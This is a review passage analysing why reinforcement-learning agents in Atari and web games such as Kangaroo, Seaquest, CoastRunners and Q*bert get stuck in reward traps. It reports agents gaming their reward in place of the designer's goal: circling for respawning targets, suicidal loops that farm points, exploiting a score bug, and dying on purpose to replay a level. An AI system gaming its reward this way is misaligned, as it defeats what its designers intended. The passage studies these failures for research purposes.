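DeepMind has published scores of 14,112 for its agent R2D2, 24,034 for Agent57 and 35,100 for NGU. R2D2's score is very close to those of Ye and colleagues' agents, so it may have been stuck in the same corner, but the score alone can't establish that. Agent57 and NGU clearly found a way to score more, which could have been faster punching, more fruit, or an occasional rescue. The human record is about 40 times NGU's score and probably involved completing many levels, though that is also inferred from the score.

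PPO's scores vary even more than this, although every study used nominally the same algorithm. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) are also relevant to the comparison.

| PPO score | Study | Training | Notable conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 790 | Delfosse and colleagues, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks* | 20 million frames | Random repeats of actions, unclipped rewards |
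| 13,297 | Delfosse and colleagues, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks* | 20 million frames | No random repeats, clipped rewards |
| 1,838 | Delfosse and colleagues, *HackAtari* | 10 million frames | Default settings of a public PPO program |
| 13,525 | Delfosse and colleagues, 2025 | 200 million frames | Random repeats of actions |
| 14,592 | Ye and colleagues | 40 million steps | First level restarts after completion |

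The first two rows make the best comparison because one team ran both for the same number of frames, though with different versions of the Atari software. A quarter of the time, the newer version repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose, which makes punches harder to time. It also holds each action for five frames instead of four. The team clipped rewards only with the older version, where the score was 17 times as high. Because all three conditions changed together, these rows don't show which mattered most.

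Random repeats also overrode a quarter of the 2025 agents' choices, yet those agents reached 13,525 points with ten times as much training. The repeats may therefore slow learning, but they don't prevent a high score. Training for only 10 million frames probably also explains much of the other agent's score of 1,838. The studies also differ in their networks and training settings, so the table doesn't show exactly how much training length matters.

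A low score is weak evidence of a reward trap. The agent with 790 points did not complete the level, and it earned only about a quarter of the human baseline, so it may not have learned to punch well either. To show that it was trapped, someone would have to train it longer and find that it stayed on the first floor.

The evidence is better for the high-scoring agents. Increasing the training from 20 million to 200 million frames did not take PPO beyond the 13,000s, although the conditions were not identical. Two improved versions of DQN, trained for 200 million frames in the 2025 study, finished at 13,588 and 14,269. The cluster of scores between 13,000 and 15,000 suggests a common ceiling. Ye and colleagues describe agents that keep punching until time runs out, and the time limit would restrict how many monkeys an agent can hit before it loses its last life. Counting the punches in each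 game would test this explanation.

### HackAtari: the game without monkeys

Taking away an agent's source of points is a more direct way to find out what it has learned. The HackAtari tool makes such changes by editing a game's memory while it runs, because the games' source code isn't public.

An Atari game stores the position, colour and speed of its objects in numbered memory cells. HackAtari's developers worked out what many of these cells control, and the tool overwrites them either at every step or at the start of an episode. A game may store the same property in more than one cell, so the developers had to find the one that controls it. In *Pong*, for example, cells 21 and 50 both hold the position of the opponent's paddle. Changing cell 21 moves the paddle, but changing cell 50 has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step.

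For *Kangaroo*, Delfosse and colleagues used the tool to remove the monkeys and the coconuts, so the kangaroo could walk to her joey without danger. They tested PPO agents trained on the normal game, PPO agents trained on the new version, and at least three people who had practised only the normal game.

| Player | Normal game | Without monkeys and coconuts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on the normal game | 1,838 | 0 |
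| PPO, trained without monkeys and coconuts | – | 0 |
| People, practised on the normal game | 2,344 | 12,200 |

The human players scored about five times as much once the way was clear. The PPO agents trained on the normal game earned nothing, not even from a piece of fruit. This is consistent with the agents staying in one place and waiting for monkeys.

Delfosse and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with agents trained for 200 million frames. Six algorithms averaged between 6,244 and 14,269 points in the normal game. Without the monkeys and coconuts, PPO fell from 13,525 to 0, and the best of the six scored 81. Six other PPO agents, given information about objects in various formats, also all scored 0. In a larger study of people who were not expert players, the average rose from 460 to 2,431. Scores differed widely between the two human studies, perhaps because the players differed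 in skill, but they rose roughly fivefold in both.

The 2025 paper interprets such drops as evidence that agents rely on shortcuts instead of learning the task. That is reasonable for *Kangaroo*, but the drop alone doesn't explain why the agents never climb. They had never seen the game without monkeys, and a network can behave badly in an unfamiliar situation for many reasons. An agent might score 0 because it can't climb, or because it can climb but has always received more reward for punching.

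Agents trained without monkeys had no easy reward to distract them and no danger on the way up, but they still scored 0. Random play also scored 0, so these agents probably never came across a reward to learn from. The monkeys are therefore not the only reason agents fail to climb. The first reward is also too far away for ordinary exploration to find.

Agents learned to reach the joey when Delfosse and colleagues shortened the route. Their "Safe and Close" variant removes the dangers and also starts the kangaroo on the first, second or third floor at random. This comes somewhat closer than the normal game to meeting the condition for Mei and colleagues' guarantee, which requires that episodes sometimes begin in every state. An agent that starts on the third floor is close to the reward, and after finding it, the agent can learn the earlier parts of the route from episodes that begin lower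 down.

### Does punching pay more than the rescue?

The case for a specification failure rests largely on one score comparison. *HackAtari* (Delfosse and colleagues) reports that fighting monkeys earns 4.5 times as many points as pursuing the goal in the manual. The paper supports this with learning curves from agents that learned to punch in the normal game and agents that learned to reach the joey in "Safe and Close".

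That comparison shows what two groups of agents scored within 10 million frames in two different versions of the game, not the most that either strategy could score. If the punching agents scored about 1,838, as PPO did in the same paper's main test, the climbing agents would have scored about 410, given the ratio of 4.5. Yet human players in that paper averaged 12,200 points in a game with no monkeys to punch, starting from the bottom floor. The route to the joey, with the fruit along it, can evidently yield far more points than those agents had learned to collect.

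The scores in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks* also complicate its claim that punching earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues gave some of their agents an extra reward for progress towards the joey, and these agents completed the level and scored 4,050 points. Similar agents without the extra reward scored 2,777 and did not complete it. The agents with the extra reward also had a more carefully chosen list of objects and actions, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the rescue alone. It does show that agents that complete the level can outscore agents that don't, under the same rules. Only PPO scored higher, with 13,297 points, on the older version of the software with clipped rewards.

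Ye and colleagues provide much stronger evidence that a better policy exists. One of their DQN agents learned from games played with the help of hand-written rules and ready-made skills. It averaged 114,665 points, nearly eight times the ordinary DQN agent's score, and reached the top floor in all 30 test games. Both agents played under the same rules, so the ordinary agent's policy was clearly not the best available.

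Their PPO results show even more directly how much the starting point matters. After practising climbing, a PPO network averaged only 2,754 points, less than a fifth of what the corner-punching agent earned. Ye and colleagues then trained it on the game in the ordinary way, without the rules or the ready-made skills, and its score rose to 131,842, about nine times what the same algorithm reaches from an untrained start. This training did not lead the agent to the corner, which suggests that the points do not favour punching at every level of skill.

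The extra practice also gave this agent more total training than the ordinary one. That is unlikely to explain the difference, because PPO gained little from training for 200 million frames in the 2025 study.

### Why climbing can look like the worse choice

An agent that climbs badly scores lower than one that punches well. The C51 agent that Ye and colleagues taught to climb reached the top floor in every test game but scored 8,193, compared with 13,854 for the ordinary C51 agent punching in the corner. A version of PPO that still used the rules and skills during play reached the top floor in half of its games and scored about 5,000. Human beginners scored even lower. If an agent moved gradually from punching to climbing, its score would probably drop for a while before it rose.

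Policy-gradient learning makes the switch from punching to climbing difficult for the same reason as in the fork game: the first clumsy climbs score below the agent's average, so it tries them less often. An agent that already climbs fairly well can improve by making fewer errors on the same route. The *HackAtari* comparison and the later scores above 100,000 could therefore both be accurate, if the comparison used agents early in training, when punching scores higher, and the later scores came from agents that had become good at climbing.

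Restarting the level also favours agents that climb. In Ye and colleagues' setup, an agent that finishes the first level plays it again, so it can learn one route and reuse it. Suppose that punching for a whole game scores 4.5 times as many points as one rescue. An agent that completes five rescues in a game then outscores one that only punches. In the ordinary game, finishing a level leads to a different layout, so an agent would have to learn new routes before it could score as much. The score of 131,842 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how the same agent would score in the full game.

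Discounting reduces the value of rescuing the joey. All four studies in the table used a discount factor of 0.99, for an effective horizon of about 100 decisions. At 60 frames per second and four frames per decision, that is less than seven seconds of play. If the joey is 30 seconds away, the reward for reaching it is discounted to about 1% of its value at the start, while the reward for punching a monkey two seconds away keeps about 74%. Fruit on the way up would make climbing more attractive, but punching could still have the higher discounted return, even if climbing scored more over a complete game.

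More exploration would not help an agent in that position. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that discounting was not the main obstacle in their setup. The agent that went on to score 131,842 used the same discount factor, and ordinary training improved its climbing instead of undoing it. This doesn't prove that climbing is the best policy under the discounted return, since climbing could also be a local optimum. But discounting was not strong enough to draw the agent back to the corner once it could climb.

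Clipping could have a similar effect by making a rescue worth no more than a punch. But clipping isn't necessary for the failure to climb, because the agents in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks* that scored 790 and 2,777 trained on unclipped rewards and still did not complete the level. Their scores were too low to show what an agent skilled at punching would do without clipping. A useful test would be to train PPO on the normal game for 200 million frames, changing only whether rewards are clipped, and record the highest floor it reaches in each case.

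### Which failure is it?

In Ye and colleagues' version of the game, the corner-punching is an optimisation failure. Other agents earned far more under the same rules, and one of them, the DQN agent, went to the top floor every time. Whether the best-scoring policy would also rescue the joey is less certain. The floor counts show where the DQN agent went but not how it earned each point, and an even better policy could behave differently. Still, the best evidence so far is that high scores coincide with reaching the intended goal once an agent can climb well.

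The same optimisation failure very probably occurs in the ordinary game, where the levels change. NGU's 35,100 points and the human record of 1,424,600 are both well above what agents earn in the corner. Time limits and software settings vary between these results, but they are unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap between the corner and the record.

There is less evidence about whether the points in the ordinary game also reward the wrong behaviour. Bellemare and colleagues' label of "score exploit" would apply if the highest-scoring policy ignored the joey, but the corner-punching agents score too far below the maximum to be evidence of that. Delfosse and colleagues' criticism is better supported if they mean that the points guide a beginner badly, because punching earns points early and often, while the first attempts at a rescue earn few or none. To test for a score exploit, researchers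 would need to record levels completed and joeys rescued alongside the scores of the strongest players, including NGU, Agent57 and the human record holder.

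## Seaquest and Donkey Kong: collecting easy points until the game ends

In *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers. The submarine's oxygen falls at a constant rate. Deep reinforcement-learning agents often learn to shoot well but keep shooting until the oxygen runs out and the submarine explodes.

The goal in Seaquest is to retrieve as many divers as possible while dodging and shooting enemies, according to the description Delfosse and colleagues compiled for their HackAtari experiments. The player starts with one submarine and three in reserve, and gets another for every 10,000 points. Touching anything except a diver destroys the submarine. Surfacing refills the oxygen, but a submarine that comes up with fewer than six divers loses one of them.

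The description doesn't cover surfacing with no divers on board. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) write in *BlendRL* that this leads to "negative reward", which almost certainly means a lost submarine, not a deduction from the score. Ye and colleagues also treat it as a mistake, since their hand-written rule for fetching air applies only when at least one diver is on board.

Delfosse and colleagues write in one passage that only shooting earns points in Seaquest, and in another that saving six divers does too. The second account fits better with a result from Shindo and colleagues, whose agent, given rules about divers, earned reward even in a version of the game without enemies.

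### Why agents don't come up for air

To refill its oxygen, an agent has to pick up a diver and then surface. Until it has collected six divers, neither action helps without the other. Surfacing without a diver is worse than staying down, because the agent loses the submarine at once, even if it had oxygen left.

Suppose a full tank lasts long enough to shoot ten sharks. An agent that never surfaces shoots ten with each submarine. Another agent surfaces once, with half its oxygen left. If it has a diver on board, it gets a new tank and shoots 15 sharks in all. If not, it loses the submarine after five. When a share $q$ of its attempts include a diver, its average is

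$$5(1-q) + 15q = 5 + 10q$$

Surfacing therefore increases the agent's expected reward only if it has a diver more than half the time. An agent with no reason to pick up divers will usually have one less often than that, so training makes it surface less. If it surfaced later, it would lose less reward when it failed. With a tenth of the oxygen left, surfacing would neither raise nor lower its expected reward if it had a diver on one attempt in ten. But it would have to discover this timing through attempts that mostly fail.

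Discounting also reduces how much the agent values the benefit, as it does for the rescue in *Kangaroo*. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that passes a diver 20 seconds before it needs air has little reason to pick the diver up. The points it gives up may be considerable, because more enemies appear as the score rises, as Shindo and colleagues point out.

### Evidence from scores and altered games

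Shindo and colleagues report that their PPO agents in Seaquest concentrated on shooting sharks, never refilled their oxygen, and averaged 837 points. Ye and colleagues describe the same behaviour, but their PPO agents averaged 3,247 points.

| Player | *Seaquest* | *Donkey Kong* |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, Shindo and colleagues | 837 | 2,080 |
| PPO, Delfosse and colleagues | – | 3,480 |
| PPO, Ye and colleagues | 3,247 | 4,536 |
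| PPO with a list of objects, Ye and colleagues | 1,848 | 4,268 |
| DQN, Ye and colleagues | 3,259 | 3,205 |
| C51, Ye and colleagues | 4,381 | 3,393 |
| People, Shindo and colleagues | 4,425 | 7,320 |

The higher PPO score in *Seaquest* could come from better shooting or from an occasional oxygen refill. Ye and colleagues don't report how many refills occurred, so the evidence that agents stay underwater is mainly their own description of what they saw.

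HackAtari's "Infinite Oxygen" variant tests the role of the air supply by keeping the tank full. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents trained on it shot more enemies and also learned to surface once they had collected enough divers. The easy points were still available, so they can't be what had kept the agents from delivering divers. The agents probably learned to surface because a submarine with unlimited air survives long enough to run into six divers by accident, since touching them is harmless. The next trip to the surface then brings a reward the agent can learn from.

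Removing the enemies did not have the same effect. PPO failed to learn in that version, and Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the reward for saving six divers was too rare. But the oxygen still ran down, so the agents also had limited time to find the divers. Training agents with no enemies and unlimited oxygen would show whether the rare reward or the limited time mattered more.

PPO agents that Shindo and colleagues trained on the normal game scored 0 when there was nothing to shoot, much like the *Kangaroo* agents without monkeys. The unfamiliar screen may again be part of the reason.

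### Intrinsic fear: an early attempt to prevent deaths

An explicit warning might help an agent that keeps dying from the same cause. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) built one for DQN in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They were concerned about forgetting, because once an agent learns to avoid a disaster, its replay memory gradually fills with safe experience and the network can lose what it had learned about the danger.

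They demonstrated this with a game in which a player earns more reward the higher it stands on a hill but dies if it walks off the edge. DQN quickly learned to stay safe, but with further training its policy degraded to always walking uphill, which led the player off the edge.

Their remedy adds a second neural network, the fear model, which estimates the probability $F(s)$ that state $s$ will soon lead to a catastrophe. After each catastrophe, the program stores the last few states before it in a "danger" memory and the earlier states of that episode in a "safe" one. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both, so it keeps seeing dangerous states even when the agent rarely meets them. DQN then learns from a lower target:

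$$y = r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - \lambda F(s')$$

The fear factor $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. For the Atari games, Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe, set the fear factor to 0.5, and treated the last five steps before a death as dangerous.

In *Seaquest*, the agent with the fear model earned more reward than ordinary DQN but lost lives at a similar rate. In *Asteroids*, where the player shoots rocks and must avoid colliding with them, it earned more reward and also died less often. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the *Seaquest* agent may have found a strong incentive to trade lives for points.

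The short warning period could also explain the result. If each step lasts four frames, five steps take a third of a second. That may be enough time to dodge a shark, but not to swim to the surface from deep water. Lipton and colleagues saw the same problem with an agent balancing a pole on a cart. In the unsuccessful runs, the warning came only when it was too late to recover. A period of 20 steps worked better in that task.

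A longer warning might not have been enough in *Seaquest*, because the fear model doesn't distinguish between causes of death. If the agent loses a life when it surfaces without a diver, the model will learn to mark the approach to the surface as dangerous. The penalty could then discourage trips to the surface that the agent needs to make. Lipton and colleagues counted lost lives without separating collisions from suffocation, so their results don't show whether this happened.

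They also prove that a perfectly accurate fear model can do only limited harm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends a share $\varepsilon$ of its time in danger, a penalty with fear factor $\lambda$ lowers the average reward per step by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. That is reassuring only if good players rarely approach danger. With a fear factor of 0.5 and 10% of the time in danger, the limit is 0.05 per step, more than the 0.033 an agent earns by shooting one shark every 30 steps. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) is a later study of fear as a useful signal for learning agents.

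### A million points in Seaquest

The strongest agents score far more than any in the table. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) lists 999,992 points for R2D2, 999,998 for Agent57 and 1,000,000 for NGU. These scores are so close together that the agents probably reached the limit of the game's score counter.

These scores are also strong evidence that the agents surface. An agent that never refilled its oxygen would have only the four submarines it starts with and the 99 it earns on the way to a million points, so it would need about 9,700 points from each. Ye and colleagues' PPO agents averaged about 800 per submarine. An agent could conceivably score twelve times as many points on a single tank, but the best agents are much more likely to be coming up for air.

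Not doing so is therefore an optimisation failure, and Bellemare and colleagues' label "score exploit" doesn't fit agents that stop at a few thousand points.

The learning method evidently matters a great deal, and more training data is not the main reason for the difference. R2D2 used 10 billion frames and Agent57 used 100 billion, but GDI-H³, an agent that Fan helped develop, reached 1,000,000 points with 200 million frames. Ye and colleagues trained for 40 million steps, or about 160 million frames if each step lasted four frames.

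Learning to surface doesn't explain the whole difference either. Ye and colleagues trained a PPO network using rules that included fetching air and delivering divers. The network scored 1,802 at first and 4,759 after ordinary training, which is better than standard PPO but less than 0.5% of the top score. They suggest that their rules or ready-made skills may have been poor. An agent also has to dodge and shoot well as the enemies multiply, and those skills may explain much of the remaining gap.

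The human comparison in the table makes the weaker agents look better than they are. Shindo and colleagues use a human score of 4,425, which the C51 agent almost matches. Fan's percentages imply a standard human baseline of about 42,000, and on that scale Ye and colleagues' PPO agents reach less than 8%.

It is less clear that the million-point agents pursue the intended goal. A submarine can surface safely with a single diver, so an agent could pick one up, surface to refill its oxygen, lose the diver, and go back to shooting. It could repeat this without ever delivering a full group of six. If the best-scoring policy works like this, *Seaquest* has a specification failure too, and better learners would avoid suffocation without rescuing the divers. Counting the full groups that the strongest agents deliver would show whether they are rescuing divers.

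### Donkey Kong: points from barrels

In *Donkey Kong*, the player has a limited time to climb ladders to a princess at the top while an ape throws barrels down. The player can jump over the barrels or use a hammer. Ye and colleagues say the game misleads agents with early, dense rewards.

The barrels are the most likely source of those rewards. When Delfosse and colleagues removed them, the score of PPO agents trained on the normal game fell from 3,480 points to 0. We can't tell from the scores exactly what the agents had been doing instead of climbing. Either staying low and jumping over barrels or hitting them with the hammer would explain the drop.

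People averaged 7,320 points in the normal game. Without barrels, nothing could kill them, so Delfosse and colleagues stopped each player at 50,000 points, and everyone reached that total. With no barrels to score from, the players must have earned their points mainly by completing levels, which evidently earns many points.

PPO agents trained without barrels also scored 0, as did random play, so the climb is probably too long to complete by chance, as in *Kangaroo*.

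The scores in the table are fairly close, even though the algorithms differ. Ye and colleagues' four agents scored between 3,205 and 4,536, and knowing the positions of objects did not help PPO. The lowest PPO score, 2,080 from Shindo and colleagues, may be a copying error. Their paper and the HackAtari paper report the same spread for PPO, 1,032 points, and the same human average, but the HackAtari paper reports a PPO average of 3,480. If 3,480 is correct, most of the advantage that Shindo and colleagues report for their own agent in this game disappears, because that agent scored 3,541.

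Much higher scores are possible, at least when the first level restarts after each completion. In that version, Ye and colleagues' PPO agent practised with rules and ready-made skills, then trained normally, and averaged 216,793 points, about 48 times the ordinary PPO score. Results varied widely (standard deviation 125,655), but the average leaves little doubt that the ordinary agents suffered an optimisation failure.

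Ye and colleagues don't report how many levels were completed in *Donkey Kong*, so the link between these scores and reaching the princess is an inference. The human results support it, since people scored highly with no barrels to collect points from. Fan's tables of the strongest agents don't include this game.

A clumsy climber scores less than an agent that collects the easy points, and the hand-written rules and ready-made skills scored just 905 on their own. But a PPO network that had practised with them averaged 87,780 before any ordinary training, about 19 times the usual PPO score. The equivalent network in *Kangaroo* still scored well below the corner-punching agent. An agent may therefore need less skill in *Donkey Kong* than in *Kangaroo* before climbing becomes the better choice.

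### How these traps differ from Kangaroo's

A *Seaquest* agent can keep its easy reward while it learns a better policy, whereas a *Kangaroo* agent has to leave its corner to start climbing and gives up the reward from punching while it learns. Once the *Seaquest* agent surfaces reliably, it has more time to shoot, so the better policy still includes shooting. But its current behaviour uses up the oxygen and ends the game before the agent learns how to prolong it.

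*Donkey Kong* is more like *Kangaroo* because the agent must stop collecting easy points and make a long climb, but the reward it misses is much larger. Under Ye and colleagues' rules, the best agent scored about 48 times as much as ordinary PPO in *Donkey Kong*, compared with nine times in *Kangaroo*.

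## Repeating loops and standing still in other games

An agent that repeats the same few moves may have missed a better way to score or found the best one. In *Bank Heist* and several other Atari games, agents circle to collect small bonuses, although people have scored many times more. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, an agent drove in circles because that earned more points than finishing the race.

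### Loops that earn less than the game allows

The player in *Bank Heist* drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks. Toromanoff and colleagues found that bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and their agent collected the same one over and over until time ran out. They saw very similar behaviour in *Elevator Action*, *Krull* and *Tutankham*.

Their agents, Rainbow and the stronger Rainbow-IQN, trained for 200 million frames per game. Both chose among all 18 joystick-and-button combinations, learned from clipped rewards, and got no signal when they lost a life. A quarter of the time, the game repeated the agent's previous action. A game could last up to 100 hours but stopped after five minutes without a reward. The scores below are averages over 100 consecutive training games. Each score comes from a single training run, except in *Krull*, where each agent had five.

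| Game | Random play | Human baseline | Rainbow | Rainbow-IQN | World record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bank Heist* | 14 | 753 | 1,563 | 1,412 | 82,058 |
| *Elevator Action* | 4,387 | – | 85,499 | 77,010 | – |
| *Krull* | 1,567 | 2,666 | 4,697 | 9,410 | 104,100 |
| *Tutankham* | 16 | 168 | 177 | 288 | 5,384 |
| *Pitfall* | −265 | 6,464 | 0 | −21 | 114,000 |
| *Tennis* | −23.9 | −8.3 | 0 | −0.03 | – |

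In *Bank Heist*, Rainbow scored twice the human baseline but less than 2% of the world record. A much better policy exists, so the loop is an optimisation failure. The same is true of *Krull* and *Tutankham*, where the better of the two agents reached about 9% of the record in the first game and 5% in the second. Bellemare and colleagues listed both games as score exploits, but these agents scored too far below the maximum for that label to fit.

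Rainbow earned all its points in *Bank Heist* in the first five minutes. Its average was the same with a limit of 5 minutes, 30 minutes or none, so a lack of playing time doesn't explain the gap. Rainbow-IQN averaged 1,325 points after 50 million training frames, and another 150 million raised that by only 7%.

Toromanoff and colleagues did not test what keeps agents in these loops. Poor exploration and clipping are both candidates, as in *Kangaroo*.

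*Elevator Action* fits the pattern less well. It has no recorded world record or human baseline, so there is no higher score to show that a better policy exists. Toromanoff and colleagues say that agents find such loops quickly, but in this game Rainbow-IQN averaged 2 points after 10 million frames and 0 after 50 million, well below random play. By 100 million frames it averaged 43,490, so it must have found its high-scoring behaviour late.

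Time limits also affected scores differently in this game. Rainbow averaged 13,421 points with a 5-minute limit and 85,499 with a 30-minute limit, about six times as many, which is what a steady loop would produce. Removing the limit didn't raise the score further, so something else must have stopped the agent from scoring, and the paper doesn't explain what.

### Doing nothing to avoid losing points

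In *Pitfall*, an explorer runs through a jungle looking for treasure and loses points to hazards. In *Tennis*, the player loses a point whenever the opponent wins one. Toromanoff and colleagues explain that random exploration in these games brings far more penalties than rewards, so agents learn to do nothing and, in *Tennis*, stop serving.

Suppose an agent wins a share $p$ of the points it plays. Its average reward for playing a point is

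$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

The agent gets +1 for each point it wins, −1 for each point it loses, and 0 if it doesn't serve, so serving is better only if it wins more than half its points. A beginner that wins 30% averages −0.4 per point. Each update therefore makes it less likely to serve, even though it can improve only by playing.

The training record fits this account. Rainbow-IQN averaged −3.19 after 10 million frames and −0.02 after 50 million, so it evidently lost points at first and then stopped playing them. Toromanoff and colleagues mention that agents also stand still because many games start only after the player presses a particular button, which an agent may not have learned to press. That could stall an agent in *Tennis* too, but it wouldn't explain why the losses came first.

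In *Pitfall*, the human baseline of 6,464 points shows that even a beginner can collect enough treasure to outweigh the penalties. Clipping removes the difference in size between a large prize and a smaller penalty, so the agent receives +1 for the prize and −1 for the penalty.

Standing still is an optimisation failure but not strictly a reward trap, because the agent earns nothing from it. The usual human-normalised score can make it look like a success. In *Tennis*, the human baseline is −8.3, so an agent that never serves and finishes on 0 scores about 153%.

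DeepMind's Agent57 did escape, with published averages of about 18,800 points in *Pitfall* and 23.8 in *Tennis*. To reach those scores, it must have collected treasure in *Pitfall* and won nearly every point in *Tennis*. It also averaged about 23,000 in *Bank Heist*, 252,000 in *Krull* and 2,400 in *Tutankham*. DeepMind gave it extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations and trained it on 500 times as many frames as Rainbow. The scores alone don't show how much the extra rewards and the longer training each contributed.

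### CoastRunners: circling earns more than racing

Most people see the goal of *CoastRunners* as finishing a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But according to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

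The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets. The targets reappeared after each hit, and the agent timed its circle to reach them just as they came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

That comparison alone would not prove a specification failure. The human players may have been trying to win the race, and OpenAI doesn't say how many there were or what they scored. A person who raced while trying to hit as many targets as possible might have scored higher. OpenAI also makes the stronger claim that circling scores more than any boat can by completing the course normally. If that is right, the highest-scoring policy doesn't race, and the game does have a specification failure. Nobody has shown that this loop is the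 best, so the agent may have missed a higher-scoring one.

*CoastRunners* is a web game, and OpenAI labels it as one, though people often describe it as an Atari game. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) introduces the software through which the agent played it. The software shows an agent the pixels on a computer screen and gives it a virtual keyboard and mouse. Clark explains in *Building Better AI with Kongregate Games* that the first release offered a thousand environments, including many games from the web-game site Kongregate. The platform affects how to judge the evidence, because Atari games have standard human baselines and published records, while the 20% figure for *CoastRunners* rests on OpenAI's report alone.

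DeepMind (2020) attributes the circling to reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, and says the rewards for hitting targets changed which policy was best. Judging by OpenAI's report, this needs a small correction, because those points were the game's own score and OpenAI's researchers had not added them, but the effect on the agent is the same.

OpenAI proposed letting the agent imitate people, having people rate its play, or inferring from many racing games that finishing is usually the aim. These ideas all change what the agent tries to achieve. OpenAI warned that the last one could also go wrong, because an agent might learn from racing games that leaving the road brings little penalty, then apply that lesson where the stakes are higher.

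### A boat race on eight tiles

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a version of this problem small enough to work out by hand. The agent is a boat that should sail clockwise around a ring of eight tiles, and every second tile has an arrow on it. The agent gets a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile while moving clockwise, and a penalty of 1 for each step. An episode lasts 100 steps.

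An agent that sails around the ring enters an arrow tile on every second step, so its total is

$$50 \times 3 - 100 \times 1 = 50$$

An agent that repeatedly steps onto an arrow tile and back off enters it every second step, so it also earns 50. Discounting makes no difference, because both agents receive the same rewards at the same times.

Leike and colleagues also gave the environment a performance measure, hidden from the agent, that subtracts anticlockwise movement from clockwise movement. An agent that sails properly completes 12.5 laps, while one that steps back and forth makes no net progress.

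They trained A2C and Rainbow on the task for a million steps, using 20 random starts and discarding the worst quarter of the runs. Both learned to collect high reward by moving back and forth. Rainbow began with entirely random moves and reduced their share to 1% over the first 900,000 steps. That is plenty of exploration on a ring of eight tiles, so failure to find the rest of the track can't explain the agents' behavior. Moving back and forth may be easier to learn, since the agent needs to know the right move on only two tiles.

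The tie makes this a milder fault than the one in *CoastRunners*. A bonus of one point per completed lap would make sailing the better choice here, whereas a bonus for finishing in *CoastRunners* would have to outweigh the extra points from the lagoon.

Leike and colleagues draw a distinction close to the one between optimisation and specification failures. When the reward matches what the designer wants, an agent that overcomes a difficulty usually earns more, so training moves it toward the intended behaviour. A faulty reward gives the agent no reason to correct the fault. They acknowledge that it may seem unfair to judge an agent by a measure it can't see, since it can't know that moving back and forth isn't a valid way to race. They chose to hide the measure because designers outside the laboratory will also write rewards that leave out part of what they want.

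### Q*bert: a suicidal loop and a bug

The player in the Atari game *Q\*bert* hops between platforms while being chased by enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on this game with an evolution strategy, a method that improves a policy by trying random variations of it.

In each round, the program makes 798 copies of a neural network and adds different random changes to each. Every copy plays one game. The program ranks the copies by score and moves the original network towards the best 50:

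$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \sigma \sum_{i=1}^{50} w_i\, \epsilon_i$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's 1.7 million parameters, $\epsilon_i$ for the random changes that produced the $i$-th best score, and $\sigma$ for the size of the changes. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for better scores. The method uses neither discounting nor clipping, so it selects policies by their score over the whole game.

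One of the resulting agents collected some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was beside it, then jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but the points for the kill were enough to earn a new one, so it could repeat the move.

The training setup made this loop easier to learn. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let each training game continue after the agent lost a life so that it could learn strategies that span several lives. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that many DQN-style agents train on episodes that end with the first lost life. Such an agent would never experience the points it could earn with the replacement life.

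Another agent found a bug. After completing the first level, it jumped between platforms, apparently at random. For reasons unknown to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the game did not move on to the next level, but the platforms blinked and the score rose to almost a million within the time limit.

This agent's average score of 263,242 is misleading. It failed to trigger the bug and scored poorly in 22 of its 30 test games, so the other eight must account for nearly all the points. The two other training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

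The human record of 2,400,000 points is higher, but the agent had only 25,000 steps, or about 28 minutes if each step lasted four frames. Rainbow averaged 26,172 points with no time limit. The bug therefore seems to earn points far faster than ordinary play. A policy that triggered it reliably would probably score the most in half an hour, which would make this a specification failure.

The suicidal loop is harder to classify because the paper doesn't report its score. The agent could repeat the loop as long as each kill earned a new life, but it might still score less than it would by completing levels in the same time.

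Chrabaszcz and colleagues think that unclipped rewards led their agents to concentrate on large ones, sometimes at the expense of the main objective. In *Alien*, one agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where enemies appear and killed them as they arrived. It could not tell when the invincibility had run out. Removing clipping can therefore stop an agent from avoiding strikes in *Bowling* but still lead another agent away from the intended goal.

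The same method, which had found an obscure bug in another game, also got stuck in *Seaquest*. The agent sank to the bottom, fired left and right, and soon ran out of oxygen, never discovering that the submarine needs air. Its three runs averaged between 947 and 2,850 points.

### Road Runner: dying to replay the first level

In *Road Runner*, the player runs from a coyote and earns points for eating birdseed and for knocking the coyote out. Agents learn to get themselves killed at a precise moment near the end of the first level. The game then makes them repeat part of that level, where they score more than on the second level. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) describe this as a known "Score Exploit" and credit Bellemare and colleagues with the observation.

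A beginner can score more by dying early on the first level, because it would soon lose that life on the second anyway. Suppose an agent can earn 500 points on the second level before the coyote catches it, but 2,000 by dying early and replaying part of the first. The comparison would change if the agent became good at the second level, but it gets little practice there.

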